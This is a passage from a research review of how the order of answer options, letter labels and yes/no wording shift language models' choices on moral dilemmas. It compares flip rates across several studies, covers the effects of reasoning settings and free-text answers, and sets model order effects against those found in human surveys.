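*p*₋ = σ((θ − *m*) / *s*)

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The stance θ comes from a separate test in which the models rated how acceptable each course of action was. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for a tie. The susceptibility *m* is how far the answer format shifts the model along this scale, and *s* describes how gradually its choices change with its stance. A model with a small *s* moves abruptly from almost always rejecting an action to almost always choosing it.

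For the word effect in Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the estimates were *m* = −0.416 and *s* = 0.375. The table shows what these values imply for dilemmas in which the model leans towards an action to different degrees. The last column keeps *m* but assumes a more decisive model, with *s* = 0.1.

| Stance θ | Haiku: action chosen when "yes" stands for it | Haiku: action chosen when "no" stands for it | Haiku: *b* | More decisive model: *b* |
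|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | −0.50 | −0.97 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 92% | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 97% | −0.19 | −0.01 |

At a tie, the bias is almost twice as large in the more decisive model. When θ is 0.9, that model chooses the action nearly every time in both versions, so the bias almost vanishes although *m* has not changed. This effect, called saturation, occurs when both probabilities are so close to 100% or 0% that the format can barely change them.

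A small average bias can therefore have different causes. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a strong pull towards either word should have been visible. Its estimated susceptibility was only −0.03, which is good evidence that the pull is weak. A moderate effect is still possible, because the interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09.

Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas. Its average bias was small, but it may have favoured "no" and, less strongly, the first option. These two biases would partly cancel out when "yes" came first. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning changed its choices so abruptly on either side of a tie that the data were not enough to estimate how susceptible it was.

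Huang tested the logistic curve's predictions on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before analysing the model's yes/no answers. The curve predicted a word term of −0.44 and a position term of −0.37, and the observed terms were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were much poorer, correlating with the observed effects at only 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. Assuming that the position term would be the same as in the first set of dilemmas gave a better result than the curve. The curve explains well why the bias is largest near a tie, but this test gives little reason to trust it to predict how a model will answer a particular question.

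### What reasoning changed

Reasoning usually reduced the largest biases, but it did not affect the word and the position equally:

| Model | Change in reasoning setting | Word term | Position term |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off to a budget of 8,000 tokens | −0.70 to −0.15 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off to a budget of 8,000 tokens | −0.40 to −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off to maximum | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.09 to +0.02 |
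| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off to maximum | −0.15 to −0.16 | −0.13 to −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None to high | +0.01 to +0.10 | +0.01 to +0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None to high | −0.03 to −0.02 | −0.05 to −0.08 |

In Sonnet 4.6, the position effect almost disappeared while the word effect remained. In GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning introduced a pull towards "yes", which was stronger at the low setting (+0.18) than at the high one. Luna's yes/no figures hardly changed, but its verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 at the low setting and +0.22 at the high one, an improvement that the yes/no answers alone would not show.

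The result for Sonnet 4.6 is less certain than it looks in the table. With maximum reasoning, the model often added formatting that the study's standard method could not parse, so about a third of its answers were missing. When Huang recovered them with a more lenient method, the word term was −0.11 instead of −0.16, and the position term stayed at −0.02.

Huang also collected the answers with reasoning about two weeks after those without it, and the model's behaviour may have changed in the meantime. On a smaller set of questions, a related measure of the model's order effect roughly halved between June and August, although the model's name stayed the same and reasoning was off both times. Its bias towards "no" did not change. A study that compares reasoning settings should therefore test them at the same time.

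Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of requests, and Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. A researcher who compared these settings with one where reasoning was turned off could wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect.

Reasoning sometimes reduced a model's average bias without reducing its bias in the hardest dilemmas. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced the estimated susceptibility to the word from −0.416 to −0.170, but it also made the model more decisive, lowering *s* from 0.375 to 0.140. In the logistic formula, the bias at an exact tie depends on the ratio of *m* to *s*, which hardly changed, so the estimates imply a bias at a tie of −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it. Reasoning seems to have narrowed the range of dilemmas in which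 the word mattered without reducing its influence on the most evenly balanced ones.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Since the biases come from the answer format, Huang also tried removing it. The model read the story and had to state the single course of action it would take, without using yes, no or a letter. A second language model then recorded which course the first model had chosen, or that it had not clearly chosen either. This leaves no answer word, label or option order to influence the first model, although the story still has to mention the facts in some order.

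Models rarely avoided the question by discussing both sides. Huang used judges from two model families, and both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations. The judges sometimes disagreed about whether a model had made a choice, but they never recorded opposite choices in the 22,471 replies where both found one.

The second model also had to choose between labels, so it could have introduced an order effect of its own. To check this, Huang swapped the order of the second model's options in 2,257 cases and replaced the labels in another 1,123. None of the recorded choices changed to the opposite course. Deciding what someone else has recommended is much easier than deciding what to recommend, so the judges probably favored one option strongly in nearly every case.

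Huang, the study's sole author, also read 120 of the hardest replies without seeing the judges' decisions. Huang almost always agreed with the judges about which course the model had chosen, but agreed less often about whether it had chosen at all (88% with one judge and 78% with the other). No one else did this check, and a second reader might have disagreed about which replies made a choice.

Across the dilemmas, the free-text choices correlated at 0.87 with the acceptability ratings in the typical configuration, and equally well with the yes/no answers after Huang had balanced the word and the order. So the three methods ranked the dilemmas similarly. They may still have given different percentages, because the correlation would stay high even if one method shifted every answer towards the same course of action by a similar amount.

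## How often a swap changes a model's moral choice

In tests that swapped the order of the options, language models changed from under 1% to over 80% of their moral choices. Differences between models explain only part of this range, since Llama 2 13B changed 2.3% of its choices in one test and 81.3% in another. The tests used different dilemmas, labels and ways of recording the choice.

### Clear and ambiguous dilemmas

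The dilemmas behind the higher figure come from MoralChoice, a survey designed for language models. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave it to 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. The survey has 687 clear scenarios, in which one action is plainly better, and 680 ambiguous ones, in which both actions have drawbacks. In one clear scenario, a marathon runner can stay on the route or take a shortcut that nobody is likely to notice. In an ambiguous scenario similar to the wedding speech, a friend is ashamed of her looks after expensive cosmetic surgery, and you can tell her that she is beautiful or give your honest opinion.

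Each model answered every scenario in three formats, with the options in both orders: choosing A or B, repeating the text of an option, and answering yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action over the other. In the yes/no format, swapping the actions reverses what "yes" means, so a tendency to answer "yes" would look like an order effect.

Scherrer and colleagues measured how much the model's probabilities differed between the formats and orders. Their index of inconsistency is 0 if the probabilities never change, and 1 if the model is certain of one action in half of the versions and of the other action in the rest. The index rises only slightly with moderate changes. If it uses the same units as the paper's other figures, a model that chooses honesty 70% of the time when that option comes first and 56% when it comes last, in every format, would score only about 0.015. A model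 that moved from 85% to 15%, an order shift of 70 points, would score about 0.39 and still count as consistent, because Scherrer and colleagues set the limit at 0.4.

The paper plots the effect of order separately for each format but doesn't report how often swapping the options changed a model's choice. Five models were sensitive to order in all three formats: Cohere's command-medium and four early OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001).

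Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, used the same scenarios to measure how often 12 models kept their choice. In the basic test, the two texts changed places while the letter A stayed at the top. The table converts the results into flip rates:

| Model | Clear scenarios | Ambiguous scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 13B | 28.2% | 81.3% |
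| Llama 2 70B | 11.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 47.6% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 18.8% | 39.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 38.8% |
| Phi-2 | 1.9% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.9% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1% | 12.4% |
| Average | 13.5% | 48.4% |

Little of this is due to chance, because Zhou and colleagues recorded the most probable letter for the ten open models and set the two commercial models so that their answers varied as little as possible. A model that guessed at random would change only about half of its choices, but six of the 12 models changed more than half in the ambiguous scenarios, so they must have systematically favoured a letter or a position.

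All 12 models flipped more often in the ambiguous scenarios. The simple model of letter preferences described earlier predicts this, because the same preference for a letter changes more answers when the options are evenly matched. But the ambiguous scenarios also have longer descriptions (36 words on average, compared with 15) and shorter options (8 words, compared with 12), and these differences may have influenced the flip rates too.

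A model may consistently choose one option in a dilemma that people find ambiguous. Across all the formats and orders, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 each chose to tell the friend that she is beautiful at least 75% of the time. Swapping the options should rarely change such a consistent choice.

Across the ten open models that Zhou and colleagues compared, average confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in consistency. Confidence here is the probability that a model gave to its chosen letter, which was usually higher in the clear scenarios. Gemma 2B was highly confident and changed 68.1% of its choices in the ambiguous scenarios, while Phi-2 was much less confident and changed 33.2%. A model can be confident because it strongly prefers a letter or a position, regardless of the option's content.

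### Changing the letter, the position or both

The basic test changes both the letter and the position of each action. Zhou and colleagues added two swaps that change only one of them. Applied to the wedding question, the four versions would look like this:

| Version | First line | Second line | What changes for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Tell him that it is dull. | B. Tell him that it is good. | |
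| Texts exchanged | A. Tell him that it is good. | B. Tell him that it is dull. | Letter and position |
| Letters exchanged | B. Tell him that it is dull. | A. Tell him that it is good. | Letter only |
| Lines exchanged | B. Tell him that it is good. | A. Tell him that it is dull. | Position only |

In the ambiguous scenarios, the average flip rate was 41.7% when only the letters changed and 24.6% when only the positions changed. The letter mattered more overall, as Zheng and colleagues found with exam questions, but the models differed. Llama 2 13B nearly always chose B, so it changed 89.3% of its choices when the letters changed and 10.0% when the positions changed. Gemma 2B changed 11.8% of its choices when the letters changed and 60.4% when the positions changed.

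Exchanging the texts can also hide a bias, because a preference for a letter and a preference for a position may pull in opposite directions. This may have happened with GPT-3.5-turbo in the clear scenarios. The paper's examples list the commonsense action first, as A. If the original version always did so, a preference for the letter A and a preference for the last position would have had these effects:

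| Version | Place of the commonsense action | Preference for A | Preference for last place | Choices that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Texts exchanged | B, last | Works against it | Favours it | 90.8% |
| Letters exchanged | B, first | Works against it | Works against it | 46.6% |
| Lines exchanged | A, last | Favours it | Favours it | 98.3% |

The two preferences partly cancel out in the original version and the one with the texts exchanged, so GPT-3.5-turbo appears fairly stable. When both preferences work against the commonsense action, more than half of its choices change. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits all three figures. A low flip rate after the usual swap is therefore weak evidence that a model has no preference for a letter or a position.

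Zhou and colleagues combine the three rates into one score meant to correct for both biases. The score multiplies each rate by a factor that depends on how much the rates differ and on a weight the researchers chose. The correction seems to change little on average. The paper's overall consistency figures are 60.7% for ambiguous scenarios and 84.8% for clear ones, compared with plain averages of 61.7% and 85.2%. Neither average is easy to interpret. For example, a model that always answered B would score 33% on the plain average, because exchanging the lines would never change its choice.

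GPT-3.5-turbo was more consistent when the options had no letters and it answered by repeating the text of the one it preferred. Its flip rate fell from 59.1% to 28.4% in the ambiguous scenarios and from 9.2% to 3.1% in the clear ones. This is direct evidence that the answer format contributes to high flip rates, although removing the letters also changed the kind of answer the model had to give.

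The lowest flip rates also come from a test without letters. In their multilingual trolley study, Jin and colleagues swapped the two parties in their bulleted lists and checked whether each of 19 models still saved the same one. GPT-4o mini did so 99.5% of the time, GPT-3 did so 87.1% of the time, and the other 17 models fell between 94.1% and 99.2%. Five of the Llama models also appear in Zhou and colleagues' study, where they flipped much more often:

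| Model | Ambiguous scenarios, letter and position changed | Ambiguous scenarios, only position changed | Trolley problems without letters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4% | 39.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.3% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 79.1% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.3% | 34.3% | 4.2% |

For Llama 2 13B and 70B, keeping each letter with its text removes most of the gap between the two studies, so the letters are probably the main reason for the gap in these two models. For Llama 3 70B, doing so widens the gap, so something else must matter as well.

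The dilemmas may be part of the reason. Many of the trolley questions involve a single contrast, such as people against pets, and a model may firmly prefer one side. GPT-4o mini, the most consistent model, always saved people over animals. Across the 19 models, those whose preferences differed more from people's also tended to be more consistent (a correlation of about 0.6), and the models that differed most from people often had extreme preferences. This supports the idea that firm preferences make a choice less sensitive to order, but a correlation across so few models can't establish it.

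Jin and colleagues also supplied the start of the answer ("it should save"), so the model only had to name a party. This reduced refusals but did not eliminate them. If a refusal in both orders counted as the same response, the remaining refusals would have raised the consistency rates.

Rewording the question may have changed more answers than swapping the options. Jin and colleagues tested five paraphrases of the opening sentence with Llama 3 8B and 70B in 14 languages. Any two versions produced the same choice about 81% of the time, while the models kept 94.1% and 95.8% of their choices after the swap. The comparison is rough because the two checks may not have covered the same languages.

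### How order can look like a moral preference

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also studied a self-driving car with failed brakes, but found that the models' answers changed easily. They first repeated a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto that asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto's software had made the option that saved more lives Case 1 in 6,256 scenarios and Case 2 in only 2,086. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour saving more lives 75% of the time, and to favour saving pets over people about 75% of the time.

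Oh and Demberg therefore generated 50,000 new scenarios in which each kind of option was equally likely to come first or second. They then changed the prompt in several ways and counted how often four open models chose a different option. In one version the two labels changed places, and in another the two texts did. They also made changes that should not matter at all, such as putting double bars between the parts of the prompt:

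| Model | Double bars added | Labels exchanged | Texts exchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.4% | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.5% | 10.0% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.2% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 36.7% | 19.3% |

The models drew their answers partly at random, so some answers could change even when the options stayed in the same order. Oh and Demberg don't report how often this happened, and they treat 0% as the result to expect from a robust model. The changes after adding double bars provide a rough baseline, although the bars may have an effect of their own. Adding them changed 10.9% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, so much of its 19.3% flip rate after the texts were exchanged may be unrelated to order. For Mistral 7B, exchanging the texts had a far larger effect than adding the bars.

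Oh and Demberg's figures for Mistral 7B fit a preference for a position better than a preference for a particular label, which is what they conclude it had. A model that favoured "Case 2" would have changed its choice when that label moved to the other text, but exchanging the labels changed only 10.0% of Mistral 7B's answers, slightly fewer than the double bars did. Mistral 7B usually kept its choice when the labels moved and changed it when the texts moved, as a model that favoured the first or the last text would.

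In Llama 3.1 70B, swapping the labels changed nearly twice as many answers as swapping the texts. Opposing preferences for a label and a position could produce this pattern, as they may have in GPT-3.5-turbo. The unusual layout, with Case 2 printed above Case 1, could also have confused the model.

Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", while keeping the order the same, changed between 19.8% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 53.2% (Llama 2 7B) of the answers. This makes some of the study's other results hard to interpret, because when Oh and Demberg swapped the texts in the "(A)" and "(B)" version, they compared the answers with those from the original "Case 1" and "Case 2" version. The 26.1% of answers that changed for Llama 3.1 70B therefore reflect both the new labels and the new order.

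GPT-4 provides the clearest comparison with Jin and colleagues' results, because both studies tested the same version of it on dilemmas about a self-driving car. In 10,000 of the rebalanced scenarios, GPT-4 chose Case 1 32.8% of the time and Case 2 59.4% of the time, and gave no valid answer to the rest. Each kind of option was equally likely to be in either place, so the difference between the two shares gives an approximate order shift, which is −29 points among the valid answers. Swapping the two cases would therefore have changed at least 29% of GPT-4's choices, compared with 1.7% in Jin and colleagues' test.

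A difference between models can't explain this gap. The labels are one possible cause. Another is that Oh and Demberg's scenarios were longer and could combine several contrasts, such as young pedestrians who were breaking the law versus elderly passengers who were not. Neither study varied the labels and scenario complexity separately in GPT-4, so both explanations are only plausible.

The same calculation gives a shift of about −7 points for Llama 3.1 70B, which is a mild average preference for the second case. However, 19.3% of the model's answers changed when the texts changed places. Some of those changes were probably random, and others may have favoured the first case and cancelled out in the average. One version of the open model OLMo chose the second case 99% of the time. Its order shift was about −98 points, so a moral preference could have determined very few of its answers.

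Oh and Demberg's results also give some support to the idea that clearer choices are more stable. They separately analysed scenarios whose options differed in one respect, and counted a choice as changed if any of three versions of the prompt gave a different answer. Averaged over the changes to the prompt, Llama 3 8B changed 45% of its choices when the options differed in the number of lives and 67% when they differed in gender. But Llama 2 7B changed 73% of its choices about the number of lives and only 51% of those about social status. In Llama 2 7B, preferences for particular labels seem to have outweighed any effect of the number of lives.

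### When the order changes whether a model answers

A swap can also make a model more or less likely to choose at all. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found this in the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma, which resemble the Switch and Push cases described earlier. The prompt named the dilemma and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or the equivalent question about pushing. It ended with an instruction to answer only with "Yes or No", or with "No or Yes" in the reversed version. Four OpenAI models answered each version 100 times.

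In the footbridge dilemma, the two models that reason before they answer, o3-mini and o3, responded as follows:

| Model | Order of the answers | "Yes" | "No" | Refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | Yes or No | 2% | 12% | 86% |
| o3-mini | No or Yes | 2% | 46% | 52% |
| o3 | Yes or No | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| o3 | No or Yes | 6% | 66% | 28% |

Putting "no" first hardly changed the share of "yes" answers, which favoured pushing. But it raised the share of "no" answers by 34 points in o3-mini and 26 points in o3, because the models refused less often. The size of the order effect a researcher finds therefore depends on which answer they count.

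Excluding refusals doesn't solve the problem. Among o3-mini's answers that took a side, the share of "yes" fell from 14% to 4%, but the 14% is based on only 14 answers. The remaining answers may also differ in kind from the excluded refusals.

The effects were smaller in the trolley problem. GPT-4o mini answered "yes" every time when "yes" came first and 88% of the time when it came last, an order shift of +12 points. It may have been responding mainly to the word itself, because it also answered "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". The o3-mini model answered "yes" every time in both orders. The o3 model answered "yes" 86% of the time when "yes" came first and 94% when it came last, but this was again because it gave a clear answer more often. It never answered "no" in either order.

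GPT-4o said "yes" 14% of the time in both orders. With 100 answers per version, the test could have missed a true shift of up to about 10 points in either direction. The wording had a far larger effect. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", or described the dilemma instead of naming it, GPT-4o said "yes" 99% to 100% of the time. In most of its replies to the original question, it had refused or given no clear answer, so the 14% figure is weak evidence of its moral view.

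GPT-4o's answers also changed over time, although the model's name and version stayed the same. It had said "yes" 30% of the time when Himmelreich asked the original question nine days earlier. Himmelreich tested both orders on the same day. If he had tested them nine days apart, this change could have looked like a 16-point order shift, larger than any shift in "yes" answers he found.

### Differences between models and the effect of reasoning

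Larger models did not always change their choices less often than smaller ones. In the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, Llama 3 70B changed 24.3% of its choices when the option texts were swapped and Llama 3 8B changed 67.1%. But Llama 2 70B changed more of its choices than Llama 2 7B, which was trained on the same data.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is also mixed. When GPT-3.5-turbo reasoned step by step before choosing A or B, its average consistency over Zhou and colleagues' three swaps rose from 53.9% to 59.4% in the ambiguous scenarios and from 78.3% to 83.8% in the clear ones. When the options had no letters, reasoning lowered consistency from 71.6% to 70.7% in the ambiguous scenarios and from 96.9% to 91.3% in the clear ones. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped more than reasoning did, raising consistency in the ambiguous scenarios to 78.9% when the options were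 lettered.

The two reasoning models Himmelreich tested gave stable verdicts on the trolley problem, but two models are too few to show that reasoning made the verdicts stable. Huang provides better evidence, having changed the reasoning setting within the same model and found that the position effect usually shrank. Reasoning may therefore explain some of the differences between studies, but none of the five studies compared here tested its effect in a recent model while keeping everything else the same.

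None of the five studies includes a model released since August 2026. Ok and colleagues tested newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Luna, but used exam questions.

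## Comparing the size of the effect in models and people

Changing the order of the options has shifted some language models' answers to a single question by more than 90 percentage points, while most experiments on people find shifts of a few points. These figures are hard to compare because the researchers who reversed the options for models usually didn't do the same for people. They compared the models with people who had seen only one order, or with survey research that used other questions.

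### GPT-3.5 on questions from a replication project

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5 questions from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people. They ran each study about 1,000 times. On each of nine questions that divide people, the model gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered matters of opinion almost as uniformly as people would answer a simple sum.

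They then reversed the options for those nine questions. Three of the nine are moral. One asks whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. The other two ask how much blame or praise the chairman of a company deserves for a harmful or helpful side effect of his decision. The table includes all three, along with the two other questions that changed most:

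| Question | Answer | Chosen when first | Chosen when last | Order shift (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Own political position | Strongly conservative | 0% | 99.6% | −99.6 |
| Praise for the helpful side effect (moral) | A lot of praise | 3.5% | 99.2% | −95.7 |
| Blame for the harmful side effect (moral) | A lot of blame | 94% | 100% | −6 |
| Pushing the man (moral) | Impermissible | Over 99% | Over 99% | Under 1 either way |
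| A 1% chance of a film star's kiss or of $50 | The kiss | 100% | 54% | +46 |

The model's answer about its politics was whichever option came last, strongly conservative or strongly liberal. Its judgment about praise also reversed, with 96.3% of answers giving the chairman no praise when that option came last. Answers to the other four questions changed by at most 8 points.

GPT-3.5's later answers suggest that the political label it chose meant little. After choosing the label, it rated how relevant harm, fairness, loyalty to a group, authority and purity are to deciding what is right or wrong. The average ratings from the "conservative" and "liberal" runs differed by at most 0.19 points on any of these. In an earlier study of people, liberals and conservatives differed by 1.44 points on purity.

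The footbridge verdict didn't change with the order of the options, but this doesn't show that the order had no effect on the model. The blame and praise questions show why. Suppose that putting an option last multiplies its odds by a fixed factor, and consider only the two ends of the scale. The praise answers then imply a factor of about 70, and a preference for "a lot of praise" over "no praise" of only 2.5 to 1. The same factor would fit the blame answers if the model preferred "a lot of blame" by about 1,100 to 1. A strong view about harm could therefore have hidden an equally strong effect of order, and the same may be true of the footbridge question. However, the model favoured the first option in the question about the kiss, so it did not always lean towards the last.

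Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options only for questions on which the model had given the same answer nearly every time. They did not reverse it for the version of the trolley problem that involves diverting the trolley, where 36% of the model's answers were that diverting it is permissible and 64% that it is impermissible. Order could have a larger effect on questions where the model's answers are more evenly split.

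The study did not give human participants the reversed order, so it did not measure an order effect in people. Their answers still limit how large a recency effect could have been. People probably saw the options in GPT-3.5's original order, since Park and colleagues reused the project's questions. If so, 23% of people chose a conservative label when those labels came last, and moving them to the front could have lowered this figure by at most 23 points. Only 1% chose "a lot of praise", so a recency effect for that answer could be at most 1 point. In that case, people could not have shown a recency effect close to the model's on either question. The same reasoning does little to limit the possible effect on the footbridge question, where 83% of people called the push impermissible.

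### Response order in opinion surveys

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) reversed the options in 271 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They collected 50 answers to each version from each of nine models, all variants of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. One question was about how important having children is for a woman to live a fulfilling life, but the results don't separate such questions from those on politics or technology.

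Tjuatja and colleagues tested only models. They took the human pattern from earlier research on written surveys, in which people favoured options near the top of the list. They gave each model a score, which they describe as positive when the model also favours those options. Four models had clearly positive scores, three had clearly negative ones, and two showed no clear effect. The highest score was +45.8 for Llama 2 13B and the lowest was −11.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Chat training seemed to reverse the direction in two Llama models. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 13B scored −9.3.

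Treating these scores as order shifts is risky. The printed formula subtracts the count for the first option in the original version from the count for the last option in the reversed version. In a question with four options, these are the same option at opposite ends of the list, so a positive score would mean recency instead of primacy. The researchers also mention converting the reversed answers back to the original order. If they did this first, the formula would compare two different options.

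Tjuatja and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to typing errors, which people can usually read past. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, reversing the options produced a score of −2.7, which could be due to chance, but scrambling letters inside the words of the question produced +16.0. Testing only the order would have missed this model's greater sensitivity to typing errors.

People who are confident of their opinions tend to be less affected by changes to a question. The researchers found no consistent relation of this kind across the nine models. In Llama 2 13B, the effect was larger on questions where the model gave more consistent answers (a correlation of −0.66 between uncertainty and the size of the effect). One possible reason is that a strong tendency towards one position can itself make a model look certain, as GPT-3.5's political answers illustrate.

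*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) is a larger study that asked models about values instead of current affairs. It used 62 questions on ten topics from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Only six or seven of the questions ask whether certain actions are morally justifiable, and the paper does not report their order effects separately. Nine models from 2024 answered every version of each question 25 times.

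Rupprecht and colleagues expected a primacy effect but found recency in all nine models. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. The order shift can't be calculated from this ratio alone, because a twentyfold rise could take an option from 1% to 20%, a shift of −19 points, or from 4% to 80%, a shift of −76. The result also combines the effects of position and label, because the researchers numbered the answers upwards from 1 in both orders, so reversing them changed each answer's number as well as its position.

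Rupprecht and colleagues compare this recency effect to the one found in people who hear survey options read aloud. But the models received text, and people who read a long list usually favour the early options. Whether the models' recency effect is human-like therefore depends on which people they are compared with. This study had no human participants either.

### People and models on the same questions

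Cheung and colleagues gave the same moral dilemmas to people and models, but they varied the wording of the questions, not the order of the options. Huang later used most of those dilemmas to measure how the order of the options shifts newer models' choices. Researchers who gave these dilemmas to people in both orders could compare their results with Huang's.

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, also asked both people and models to judge which of two replies in a Reddit discussion had persuaded the original poster. The discussions came from a forum where users invite others to change their minds. About 30% of them concerned ethics, but judging what persuaded someone is different from making a moral choice.

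To reduce position bias, the researchers had the models rate each reply from "not persuasive" to "very persuasive" and counted the higher-rated one as the model's choice. The model doesn't have to name the first or the second reply, but it still reads one before the other, which could affect the ratings. The three human participants judged 20 pairs and got 40%, 65% and 75% right. Three people are too few to estimate a human order effect of ordinary size, and their scores can't show which position they favoured.

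### The order shifts side by side

The table lists experiments on order effects in people alongside results from models. The last column shows whether respondents read a moral question and chose between two answers. Rows marked "No" are not directly comparable with a written two-option dilemma.

| Respondents | Items | Format | Order shift (points) | Source | Written moral choice between two answers? |
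|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| US adults | 548 questions, mostly political | Two options, read aloud | −2.2 on average | Holbrook and colleagues | No |
| US adults | Honesty as a desirable quality in a child | Three choices from 13 on a card | +17.3 | Krosnick and Alwin | No |
| US adults | Birth control for teenagers | Four-point scale, read aloud | +2.7 | Smith | No |
| People aged 70 and over | Making divorce more difficult | Three options, by telephone | −36.4 | Schwarz | No |
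| GPT-3.5 | Praise for a helpful side effect | Seven-point scale | −95.7 | Park and colleagues | No |
| GPT-3.5 | Pushing a man to save five people | Permissible or not | Under 1 either way | Park and colleagues | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Whom a self-driving car should save | Two labelled cases | About −29 | Oh and Demberg | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | Pulling the lever in the trolley problem | Yes or no | +12 | Himmelreich | Yes |
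| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 18 dilemmas | Yes or no | −33.2 | Huang | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | 18 dilemmas | Yes or no | −3.9 | Huang | Yes |
| Several frontier models | 240 first-person stories | Wrong or acceptable | +2.1 on average | Huang and Zhang | Yes |
| Nine older models | 271 opinion questions | Lettered options | −11.1 to +45.8, direction uncertain | Tjuatja and colleagues | No |
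| Nine models from 2024 | 62 questions about values | Numbered options | Recency, not given in points | Rupprecht and colleagues | No |

All four human rows come from experiments that varied the order of the options, but none involved a written choice between two answers to a moral question. The closest human evidence is the survey by Clayton and colleagues in which people chose between two migrants, but it doesn't provide a measure of the order shift.

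The rows marked "Yes" also differ from one another. The self-driving car study reordered two courses of action, while Huang and Himmelreich reordered the words "yes" and "no". Even so, the models differ too much from one another for any single statement about whether models are more sensitive than people. GPT-3.5's shift on praise is far larger than any human figure in the table. Haiku 4.5's shift of −33.2 is about 15 times the Gallup average, but close to that of the oldest respondents on divorce. The average in Huang and Zhang's study is about the same size as the Gallup average but in the opposite direction.

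### One system and many people

An order shift also means something different in a model. In a survey, it is an average over many people, most of whom may answer the same way in either order. A model's shift on one question comes from repeated calls to a single system. If that system always gives the same answer to a given version of the question, its shift can only be 0, +100 or −100 points. GPT-3.5's shift of −99.6 points is therefore more like one person changing their answer than like almost everyone in a country doing so.

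Averaging over many dilemmas makes the comparison fairer because the averages measure the same thing for models and people. A model with a shift of 100 points on one dilemma and none on the other 49 has a mean shift of 2 points. A survey could have the same mean if 2% of people always picked the first option and everyone else ignored the order. The two cases would still matter in different ways to someone who relies on the answers.

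Asking a model to answer as different people does not necessarily make its answers vary as much as a population's would. Park and colleagues repeated the footbridge question with descriptions of people that randomly combined traits such as age, religion and education. All 982 answers were still that the push was impermissible, while 17% of the people in Many Labs 2 called it permissible. Testing more models only partly solves this, because the results for nine models may depend heavily on which nine the researcher chose, and several may be versions of the same original system.

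An even split also means different things for people and models. People may divide equally over a dilemma even when few of them are undecided, because half may firmly favour one option and half the other. A model that splits its answers equally over repeated calls has no clear preference in that version of the question. A model can also consistently choose one option on an item that divides people almost equally. When the kiss and the $50 were both certain, 51% of people in Many Labs 2 chose the kiss, but GPT-3.5 chose it every time in both orders.

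The percentage-point shift also depends on how close a question is to a tie. In the earlier example of a preference for the letter A, the shift was 20 points on an even question and 3.9 on a lopsided one, but on both questions the odds of choosing the honest answer were 2.25 times as high in the first order as in the second. Reporting this odds ratio beside the shift would help readers tell whether a larger shift comes from a stronger order effect or a closer question. For people, the ratio should be calculated from each person's own odds, which a survey can't observe directly. The ratio for a whole sample tends to understate the effect on individuals when their views vary widely.

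### How many answers a comparison needs

The earlier estimate of about 10,000 people per order for a 2-point shift comes from a simple formula. Suppose that a researcher compares two groups of equal size, each reading one order, on a question where opinion is close to evenly divided. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

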